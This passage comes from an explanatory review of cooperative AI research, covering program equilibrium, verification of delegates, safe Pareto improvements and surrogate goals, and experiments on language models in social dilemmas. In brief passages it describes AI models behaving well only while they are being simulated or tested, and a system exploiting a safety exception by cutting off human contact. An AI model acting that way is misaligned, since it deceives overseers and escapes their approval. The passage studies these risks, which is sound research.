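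Different models mostly agreed on what the documents meant. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. Every disagreement was over a borderline case, such as whether a strategy counted as subsidising defectors. This suggests that capable models can use judgement instead of exact matching. All three were frontier models, so the comparison doesn't show how weaker ones would do.

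The cooperation also depended partly on the judge. When Mirror meets its copy, each does whatever the other does, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with its rule. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing because it interpreted Mirror as cooperative in spirit. A judge that read the document differently could have chosen taking for both copies.

Players in this game also could not lie about their strategies, because the judge applied each document as written. Glass acknowledges that the results would change if players could misrepresent their strategies. With real delegates, the difficulty is finding out whether the document accurately describes the agent.

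### What a rival would inspect in a real agent

A language model's ordinary source code reveals little about how it will behave. Its behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can work out a strategy by reading them. An exact-copy test would still work, since a computer can easily check that two sets of weights are identical. But the test would fail after any further training, however harmless, and two rival states are unlikely to run the same model.

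If both sides used the same model, they could compare prompts instead. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating each human-written prompt as the program and the language model as the machine that interprets it. Prompts are short and readable, but the pricing experiments showed that small differences in wording can change how an agent competes.

Otherwise, simulation looks more practical than proof, because it requires only running the rival's model, not understanding it. It has two serious drawbacks. The first is that a capable model might work out that it is in a simulation and behave well until it is released. Glass makes a similar point about testing AI systems, which may be optimising for how they appear in the tests. This problem probably gets worse as models become more capable.

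The other problem is secrecy. A state that gives a rival its delegate to simulate also lets the rival search it for weaknesses. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how this already happens in cryptocurrency markets. Traders submit orders as small programs, and whoever sequences the orders can see them first, simulate the results, and insert trades just before or after them at the traders' expense. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's simulating program so that it can disclose secrets conditionally, but something still has to run the programs without leaking their contents.

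### Proving that the inspected agent is the one that acts

Every construction in this section fails if a state can show its rival a peaceful delegate and deploy a different one. A visible contract for an aggressive manager fails in the same way if the owner can secretly replace the contract. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for cryptocurrency organisations, compare several ways to prevent such substitutions.

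A trusted mediator could check which model each side is running. But the mediator could also take a bribe to misreport, and Sun and colleagues note that no single agent could prove the mediator had cheated.

Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. A state could publish a digital fingerprint of its delegate's weights and attach to each decision a short mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it, without revealing the weights. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs made models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. That figure is old, but frontier models are vastly larger than GPT-2. The fingerprint shows only that the model hasn't changed, so someone must still inspect the model to find out how it behaves.

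Monitoring takes fewer resources. The parties let each agent act, check afterwards, and penalise any that broke its commitment. Sun and colleagues say that most working systems relied on this, but that it fails when a single violation can gain more than the penalty. They cite incidents in which someone exploited such a gap and caused a loss of $20 million. In an arms race, one successful surprise attack could leave nobody able to impose a penalty.

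Even a perfect proof shows only what the program decided. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs may not have the authority to carry out their decisions. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can carry out a decision about a payment because it can hold the money itself and release it only under the conditions in its code. Oesterheld's example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system managing its donations could work this way. But a state could run its approved delegate, publish a valid proof that the delegate had chosen restraint, and build the missiles anyway. Its rival would still need inspectors or satellites to find out.

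## Changing what delegates threaten: safe Pareto improvements

Programs that read each other's code can enforce almost any deal, but they don't settle how two states should divide the sea. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes an agreement that leaves this question open. The principals let their delegates bargain exactly as they otherwise would, and agree only to make a failure to reach a deal less harmful.

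A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the original interaction would have gone. Principals don't have to estimate how likely a conflict is or who would have won the bargaining. But the approach depends heavily on the delegates not changing their behaviour.

### Why cheaper conflict can leave both sides worse off

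In the sea dispute's mixed equilibrium, each state is firm 60 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 3.2. Suppose the states find a less destructive way to fight, so that each gets 1 instead of 0 when both are firm. If their delegates are still firm 60 per cent of the time, both are firm in 36 per cent of cases, and each state's expected payoff rises by 0.36 to 3.56.

But loyal delegates would change their behaviour. If the other side is firm with probability *p*, being firm now earns 8(1 − *p*) + *p*, and being moderate still earns 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.75. The delegates are then both firm at once 56 per cent of the time, and each state's expected payoff is only 2.75. The milder fight has made both states worse off because fear of the fight had restrained their delegates.

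| Each side's payoff if both are firm | Expected payoff if behaviour stays fixed | Chance that each is firm after re-optimising | Expected payoff after re-optimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 60% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.38 | 67% | 3 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 75% | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 100% | 2 |

### Holding the delegates' behaviour fixed

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, a devastating war follows. Both countries can do better by telling their commissions to raise no army and, if both demand the desert, to treat the outcome as if it were that war.

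The same method works in the sea dispute if each state can send either warships or unarmed patrol boats. Suppose warships are the better choice whatever the other side sends, so both states send them by default. Under the agreement, each state tells its delegate to use only patrol boats and to count a standoff between patrol boats as worth 0, although the state will get 1 from it.

| Delegates' choices | Payoffs the delegates go by (A, B) | Payoffs the states get (A, B) |
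|---|---|---|
| Both moderate | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A firm, B moderate | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| A moderate, B firm | 2, 8 | 2, 8 |
| Both firm | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the original game, so they have no reason to be firm more often. The states don't need to know the 60 per cent figure. If the delegates would have clashed with probability *q*, each state gains *q* on average, so no state loses even if *q* is zero.

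This is a form of strategic delegation, but unlike the owners who hired aggressive managers to change how a rival behaved, these states want to keep both sides' behaviour the same. A perfectly loyal delegate would undermine the plan, because it would see that a standoff didn't harm its principal and take more risks.

Each state must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because if A alone gave up its warships, B would send its own and win. So although the states do not have to agree on how to divide the sea, they still need public, binding instructions of the kind that program equilibrium assumes, and some way to check that no warships sail.

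### The definition and its two assumptions

Let Γ be the original game and Π(Γ) the outcome that the delegates would reach in it, which the principals can't predict. Let **u** give the principals' true payoffs from an outcome. A new game Γ<sup>s</sup>, made by restricting the delegates' options and changing the payoffs they go by, is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

**u**(Π(Γ<sup>s</sup>)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every principal.

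It is a strict improvement if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better.

To prove anything about outcomes they can't predict, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how the delegates play different games. One is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated option (one that does worse than some other option whatever the other side does) and play the same way if such an option is removed. This lets us drop the patrol boats from the original dispute.

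The other assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the options and rescaling each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant) makes the games identical. The delegates' game with patrol boats is isomorphic to the original game with warships, so delegates that would have been firm in the original game will also be firm in theirs.

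Simply making the fight less harmful fails this test. It changes each side's possible payoffs from 0, 2, 5 and 8 to 1, 2, 5 and 8, and no rescaling turns the first list into the second. We therefore can't infer anything from the assumptions about how delegates would play the new game.

Isomorphic play is reasonable to expect of an ideal reasoner, but less clearly so of real delegates. Fish and colleagues found that language models set different prices when only the wording of their prompts changed. A model trained on a great deal of writing about wars might not try as hard to avoid a standoff between patrol boats as it would to avoid a war, even if its instructions say that it should.

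### Surrogate goals

One principal can sometimes make such a change alone by giving its delegate a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from anything the principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Baumann (2017). In the 2026 paper's example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

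Suppose Bob's agent gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time, and the advertisements would cost Bob $300 in lost sales. If Alice threatens to run them, she has to do so 30 per cent of the time, which costs Bob $90 on average. If she threatens to burn the money instead, Bob loses nothing when she carries out the threat. Alice does equally well with both threats, since she gets the market 70 per cent of the time and wastes $100 otherwise.

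The agent has to respond to the two threats in almost exactly the same way. If it gave in to money-burning threats only half the time, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements, and if it gave in 90 per cent of the time, Bob would lose his market more often. But an exact match gives Alice no reason to prefer burning money, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements that the agent should care slightly more about the surrogate goal. Another option is to make the agent give in less often to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if Alice never notices the surrogate goal.

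Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, and checked whether an agent responded to both in the same way. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt, which worked worst. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, by then an old model, to answer money-burning threats with the responses it had given to the matching ordinary threats.

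A three-step procedure worked about as well. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally decides how to respond in a fresh conversation that contains only the rewritten version. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step. They separated the steps partly because a model that knew the threat was harmless to its user might be less willing to give in, just as delegates in the sea dispute behave differently when they know a clash would do little harm.

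An agent with a surrogate goal might also start protecting banknotes when nobody is making threats. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects of this kind, because it changes only how the model handles surrogate threats. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong side effects in some models and tests.

These results show that an agent can act as if it had a surrogate goal, but not that a rival would believe it. Alice will switch threats only if she trusts that Bob's agent treats both kinds of threat alike, and Bob could secretly remove the rewriting step. Surrogate goals therefore depend on the same kinds of inspection and proof as programs that read each other's code.

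### Renegotiating after a clash

Delegates that can read each other's code could also keep their original demands and agree on what to do if those demands conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues call programs that do this "renegotiation programs". Each contains a default strategy and a proposal for improving on a bad result. The program checks whether its opponent also renegotiates, then works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If their proposals for improving on that result match, both carry them out. In every other case, the program follows its default.

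In the scheduling example, if both assistants also propose slot 3 in case of a clash, the meeting takes place in that slot, and each principal gets 1 instead of nothing.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more drastic example, in which two AI systems bargain over what values to give a successor. One demands half the influence whatever happens, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, each tries to seize control without using the device. The parties could also simulate the war and honour the result, and the Center's research agenda cites single combat as a historical precedent.

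Nobody is worse off once renegotiation has happened, but a state might still refuse to offer it for fear of inviting tougher demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers some renegotiation program to any program without renegotiation, under two conditions. The player must choose renegotiation when it expects to do equally well either way. It must also be certain that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate, meaning that if no deal is reached, their programs respond just as they would have to the player's default program.

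They also show that each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where both get the lowest payoff they could have in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. In the sea dispute, this payoff is 2 each. If A is firm, B gets 2 by yielding, so a fallback worth 2 doesn't reward B for fighting instead. A fallback of 5 each would reward B for fighting, so A would have reason to refuse it.

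For two states that would otherwise have fought, getting 2 each is better than getting nothing, but it is less than the 3.2 that each expected in the original mixed equilibrium. As the first table shows, delegates that count on getting 2 after every clash will always be firm, and so will always end up with 2. The proof shows that players want to add renegotiation to whatever strategy they have chosen, but they may still choose a more aggressive strategy because they expect to renegotiate.

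### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Proving what a delegate values is hard, and it is harder when the decision-makers are people with a stake in the result. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others could detect from the players' actions. Courts or fear of a bad reputation could then enforce these promises.

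Their main example resembles the sea dispute. Melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or sending its navy. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10. A country could also claim the whole seaway, including its neighbour's waters, but this option is dominated.

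The countries agree to play a "token game" first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement", and then both reveal what they wrote. The words have no effect by themselves, but the countries have agreed in advance what they will do for each combination. These actions can include claiming the whole seaway, which neither country would normally do. If one country controls the whole seaway, it gets 8 and the other gets −1. Their total of 7 is more than they can get by dividing the disputed part.

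With suitable lotteries over the possible results, a payoff of *v* in the original dispute becomes 0.6*v* + 2 in the token game. Sharing control is worth 3.2 instead of 2. The winner of an unequal contest still gets 5, and the loser gets 2 instead of 0. The worst payoff rises from −10 to −4 by this formula. The paper gives −5.5, but the countries could reach −4 by tossing a coin between shared control and war. Because the two games are isomorphic, the countries should write down what they would otherwise have done, and they can play the token game themselves without changing anyone's goals.

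But if both parties write "navy" and the coin comes up for war, the agreement requires them to fight, even though both would rather call off the war. If they expect to call it off, writing "navy" becomes less risky, which changes their incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's improvement therefore still depends on a threat that both parties would rather not carry out.

It also can't help in the original sea dispute. Every outcome there except a fight shares out the full value of 10, so neither state's payoff of 8, 5 or 2 can rise unless the other's falls. A rescaling that leaves 8 and 2 unchanged leaves every other number unchanged too, so the payoff from a fight stays at 0. The agreement about patrol boats, which is harder to verify, does work in this game, but only because it makes the delegates value a clash differently from their principals.

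### Selling a bet on failure

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how a third party can help get around the limit. In the sea dispute, each state would write down "firm" or "moderate", but whatever they wrote, they would split the sea equally and never fight. They would then make payments that leave each with what it would have had in the original game. If one wrote "firm" and the other "moderate", for example, the moderate state would pay 3 to the firm one. If both wrote "firm", each would pay its 5 to the third party, an outside investor, and keep nothing.

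The investor buys this right in advance. An investor who expects both states to write "firm" 36 per cent of the time should pay up to 3.6 for a 36 per cent chance of receiving 10. If the investor pays 3.6 and the states share it equally, each gets 1.8 on top of the 3.2 it already expected. That brings each state to 5, as much as if they had agreed to split the sea. Both states still want to avoid writing "firm" at the same time, so their incentives haven't changed.

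The scheme works only under strict conditions. The states must not bind themselves to any strategy before the sale, because doing so would let them raise the price by making a clash more likely. They must not learn the price before they choose, and the investor must have no influence over them. They must also be able to transfer whatever they are fighting over as easily as money, which is plausible for fishing rights but not for national survival. If both states choose "firm", they must hand over everything they have just divided, even though each would be better off refusing to pay.

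### How often such improvements exist

In large games, finding a safe Pareto improvement is hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study how to infer one by linking games together. They start with a version of chicken that has an extra, dominated option, and remove that option to get a second game. They then double all the payoffs in the second game and add 4 to get a third. Players who would crash in the first game would also crash in the third, but with a better payoff. The same holds for every other outcome, so the third game is a safe improvement on the first.

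If the assumptions linking the games can take any form, checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With natural assumptions like the two above, however, an efficient algorithm can find every improvement that follows from them by repeatedly combining the links. More capable delegates may help, though they would still have to search through the possible instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in their first paper that deciding whether any suitable instructions exist is also hard in general.

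Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often improvements exist. They generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player, then searched each game for several kinds of improvement. In one variant of the token game, players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff, and in another they can pay each other.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where both sides can gain | Share of its best possible gain that a side gets under the other's favourite |
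|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the delegates' goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 46% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.1% | 15% |
| Token game, destroying payoffs | 10.6% | 8.0% | 14% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 9% |

With payments, improvements are about five times as common as in the plain token game, but in most of these cases only one side can gain. The other side isn't harmed, but it has little reason to make a binding agreement.

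The percentages are weak evidence of how many real disputes the method could help with, because random payoffs lack the structure of a war or a price war, where one outcome is far worse than the rest for everyone. The sea dispute has that structure, and none of the three token methods in the table would improve it.

### Agreeing on the improvement

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose one kind of patrol boat would leave A with 1.5 and B with 0.5 after a standoff, and another kind would do the reverse. If each state insists on the kind it prefers, they will end up using warships again.

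The last column of the table shows how serious this can be when the two sides' favourites differ. With payments, a side that accepted the other's favourite got on average only 9 per cent of what it could have gained. Changing the delegates' goals led to far less disagreement. The sides' favourites differed in only 759 of the 350,000 games, and in those games a side that gave way kept almost half of its possible gain. These figures assume that both sides know what each improvement is worth to the other, but real rivals would have reason to hide this.

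DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. In the sea dispute, their players are sure of getting at least the fallback payoff of 2, even if they don't agree on which improvement to adopt. But they can still lose any gains above 2 if they disagree about how to divide them.

### Whether the prospect of safety changes the demands

The more serious objection is that people take more risks when they expect conflict to do less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful. A rival that foresees this effect will take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more.

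The agenda gives two versions of this requirement. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. "Foreknowledge independence" is stricter and requires the agent to make the demands it would have made had it known from the start that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent of a prize meets the first requirement, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent without the prospect of a safe Pareto improvement.

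The difference matters if one side refuses to take part. Suppose A's delegate is firm 75 per cent of the time because it expects a mild clash, but B doesn't take part and is still firm 60 per cent of the time. Both sides are then firm at once 45 per cent of the time instead of 36, and when they are, they fight with warships. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether the stricter requirement is necessary, but this example is a good reason to want it.

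Oesterheld sees a gap in the justification for the whole method. A safe Pareto improvement is better than the default, but a state that can bind its delegate has other choices. A could bind its delegate to be firm and hope for 8, and the original proof doesn't show that it should prefer patrol boats. The improvement looks best to principals who already planned to let their delegates bargain freely, which may not include a state that thinks it can win a commitment race. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly close the gap with renegotiation programs, which can take any strategy as their default, including an unconditional demand.

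### Early choices that could rule the method out

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but it doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on. An early system might make a crude commitment that rules them out. The order of decisions may matter too. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain, it cares about the threats it will face, so it has reason to keep its demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, knowing that a successor with a surrogate goal will face the threats, it has little to lose by asking for too much.

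Sensible safety rules could also block surrogate goals. Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even one that would make further fighting harmless. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. But a rival, or the system itself, might exploit this exception by cutting off contact, so developers would have to define it very narrowly.

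Greater capability may not prevent these mistakes in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, from its researchers' experience rather than a formal test, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without first looking for safer alternatives.

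## Language models in social dilemmas, with and without contracts

Surrogate goals and token games require a lot from a delegate. Repeated dealings, reputations, mediators and contracts are older and simpler ways out of a social dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models use them.

They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The others were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They prompted every model to maximise its own total points, labelled the actions A0 and A1, and didn't name the game, although Gemini identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone in one of its answers.

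One of the four games, a public goods game, has exactly the same payoffs as the arming game. Each of three players can keep 1 point or put it into a pot, and the game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and shares it equally among them. A player who contributes therefore has a net loss of 0.5 points and gives each of the others 0.5.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would like to charge 5, but each gains by undercutting the other by 1, until both charge 2.

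In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner, without seeing that decision, decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares. But the partner could get 20 by keeping everything, so a wary investor holds back and each gets 4.

To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. When the models played each game once, with no mechanism to help them, they averaged 0.07. All the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games. In the arming game this earned it 0.72 points on average before rescaling, less than the 1 point it could have secured by always arming.

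### Four mechanisms in the arming game

Under repetition, the same players meet again with an 80 per cent chance after every round, and each model sees what happened in the last three rounds. As explained earlier, a threat to arm forever after one defection works in the arming game if there is at least an even chance of another round, so 80 per cent is enough. Holding back then earns 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points in total on average, and arming now earns 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7. Even if the punishment lasted only three rounds, a player who armed would gain 1 point and then lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 on average.

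Under reputation, each model meets a randomly chosen partner every round and sees that partner's record. If A arms against C because C armed earlier, someone who sees only A's actions can't tell whether A was retaliating or cheating. Players can solve this with a rule that lowers someone's standing only for arming against a partner in good standing. But to apply the rule, they need to know what A's past partners had done before, and what those partners' partners had done. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a short version of the record, with only the partner's own history, and a long version that also covers earlier partners.

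A mediator acts for anyone who delegates to it, by a rule that all players know in advance. Each model proposes a rule of its own, then votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Each model then either delegates or acts for itself. In the arming game, a good mediator holds back if both states delegate and arms for the delegating state if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by arming. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator arms for A, so A does as well as it would by arming itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than arming. This mediator is a strong intermediary in Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's sense, because it arms against a state that doesn't delegate.

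Players propose and vote on contracts in the same way, but the winning proposal is a list of payments attached to actions, and it takes effect only if every player signs. For example, a contract could require any state that arms to pay the other state 2 points.

| With the contract | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A arms** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other state does, and any payment above 1 point would have the same effect. If either state refuses to sign, both return to the original game, where they get 1 point each, so both have reason to sign. Economists have shown that payments each side promises on its own do not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so the requirement that everyone sign matters.

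Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of further rounds, and the long version of reputation also needs an unlimited history for the full result. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under each mechanism, so we can't tell from the theory which mechanism will work best or whether any of them will work.

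### Large differences in practice

The models did much better with some mechanisms than with others.

| Mechanism | Arming game | Trust | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, short history | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, long history | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
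| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the arming game, repetition, mediators and contracts all recovered most of what the models lost by defecting. The three mechanisms differed more in the harder games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and the repeated traveler's dilemma, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against.

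Reputation did worst, and the longer history made it worse, although in theory the extra information is what makes the mechanism work. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. If they did this without considering whom the partner had defected against, each punishment would have looked like a new offence to the next partner. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation did little to help a model. In the arming game, the models with reputation cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although this should have given them less reason to protect their reputations. One possible explanation is that the models handle long histories badly.

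Contracts worked well largely because one good proposal was enough for everyone. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Once a contract was in force, deciding whether to cooperate was easy. Mediators left more room for error because each model still had to work out that delegating was in its interest, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to.

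With contracts, a group of agents can do well on average while one of them signs a contract that leaves its principal with a loss. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if all three players had kept their money, though that average has a very wide margin of error (0.62 either way).

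### Letting the better earners spread

People who choose delegates will presumably drop the ones that earn little. To see how this affects cooperation, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal shares of all six models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more than the others came to make up a larger share of the population.

Without a mechanism, welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With repetition it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts it reached 1.00. Selection helps here because a mechanism penalises models that can't use it. GPT-4o earned only 0.25 against the final population under mediators, where Gemini without reasoning earned 1.00. Models that live off others' mistakes also lose their income as the mistaken models disappear. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen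 started as the second-best earner and finished second-worst. (The simulation needs a payoff for each combination of models, so it can't cover reputation, where partners change every round.)

This is the study's most encouraging result, because it means pressure to earn more can favour cooperation once the right mechanism is in place. But the simulation only changes the mix of six existing models. It doesn't include new models trained to find weaknesses in the winners, and Tewolde and colleagues leave open how the mechanisms would hold up against agents built for that purpose.

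### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Two studies from 2025 found that models that reason step by step cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in a group of four, 100 times per condition. It contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, and the table gives the percentage of trials in which each cooperated.

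| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

The effect carried over to repeated play. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but GPT-4o then contributed less and less. So a principal would rather have o1 than GPT-4o in any given group, even though every principal does better in a group without o1.

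Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found much the same in a public goods game where players could also enforce norms. Traditional models cooperated about as well as people do, but reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation. The researchers caution against treating such behaviour as evidence of intent or moral reasoning.

In *CoopEval*, the newest of these comparisons, Qwen and the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning defected as consistently as the reasoning models did. So by late 2025, switching reasoning off no longer restored cooperation. There are three possible explanations, and they have different consequences for anyone who uses these models as delegates.

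The simplest is that newer models are better at the task. A model that has to maximise its own points in a single prisoner's dilemma should defect, and GPT-4o's cooperation in *CoopEval* was a mistake. In some of its answers it even worked out which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The newer models' behaviour under the mechanisms fits this explanation well, because the same models that defected in a single game cooperated when contracts or mediators made that pay. When GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning, the most common justifications were self-interest and equilibrium play, even for cooperation. (Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what drove a choice.)

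Competence can't fully explain these results, though. In repeated games, cooperation hardly changed with the chance of another round or the length of the history, and both should matter to a player calculating its advantage. This alone proves little, because Tewolde and colleagues tested only chances of 70 to 90 per cent, all above the threshold of one half. The odd results under reputation are harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 also did poorly in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperative partner, averaging 3.4 points out of a possible 5.

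Training may have taught the models a habit instead. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, including those that answer directly, on reasoning written by earlier models. A model could learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma this way without working anything out. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma overall, perhaps because it appears so often in their training text. In a dispute that doesn't look like a textbook game, such a habit would be less reliable than real competence.

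The most worrying possibility is that reasoning models give less weight to other people's interests whatever their instructions. Li and Shirado have some evidence for this. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another, GPT-4o gave away half in 99 per cent of trials, while o1 gave away 42 per cent on average. There is no opponent to outwit in this game. A player interested only in its own gain would give nothing, so the result looks more like weakened generosity than skilled selfishness.

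But GPT-4o and o1 are different models, so they differ in more than reasoning. When extended thinking was the only thing changed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by just four points. GPT-4o's large drop also came from comparing the same model with and without reasoning, but the content of that reasoning may have mattered. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and one such list ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest.

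The evidence suggests that defection is more likely to come from models' competence at pursuing a selfish goal, with help from training, than from a general loss of goodwill. A cleaner test would run the same model with reasoning on and off under different instructions, such as maximising its own points, maximising everyone's, or no stated goal. *CoopEval* reports part of this test for Gemini 3 Flash, which defected with or without reasoning when told to maximise its own points. If competence is the right explanation, principals can still get agents to show restraint by changing the rules of the game. But if models have become less cooperative in general, an agent might also undercut others on behalf of a principal who would have preferred to be generous.

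### Contracts that the agents negotiate

The contracts in *CoopEval* are lists of numbers, and the models vote on them without talking. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents bargain over the terms in conversation. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the other. A player who steps on a square gives up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the neutral start and goal squares. Players get 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip left over, but nothing if they don't reach it.

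In the main version, players can't swap chips directly, but each can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves. Either can break that promise. This is a commitment problem, because the player who pays first relies on the other to pay afterwards. Without contracts, the agents broke 32 per cent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

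Before the first move, the agents had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds. In the first, a language model acting as judge turned the agreement into structured data listing which player would pay for which squares. The game then made the payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In the second, the contract stayed in plain English, and the judge reread the whole negotiation each turn to decide whether it covered a move. The third kind split the 20 points for reaching the goal instead of setting payments for squares.

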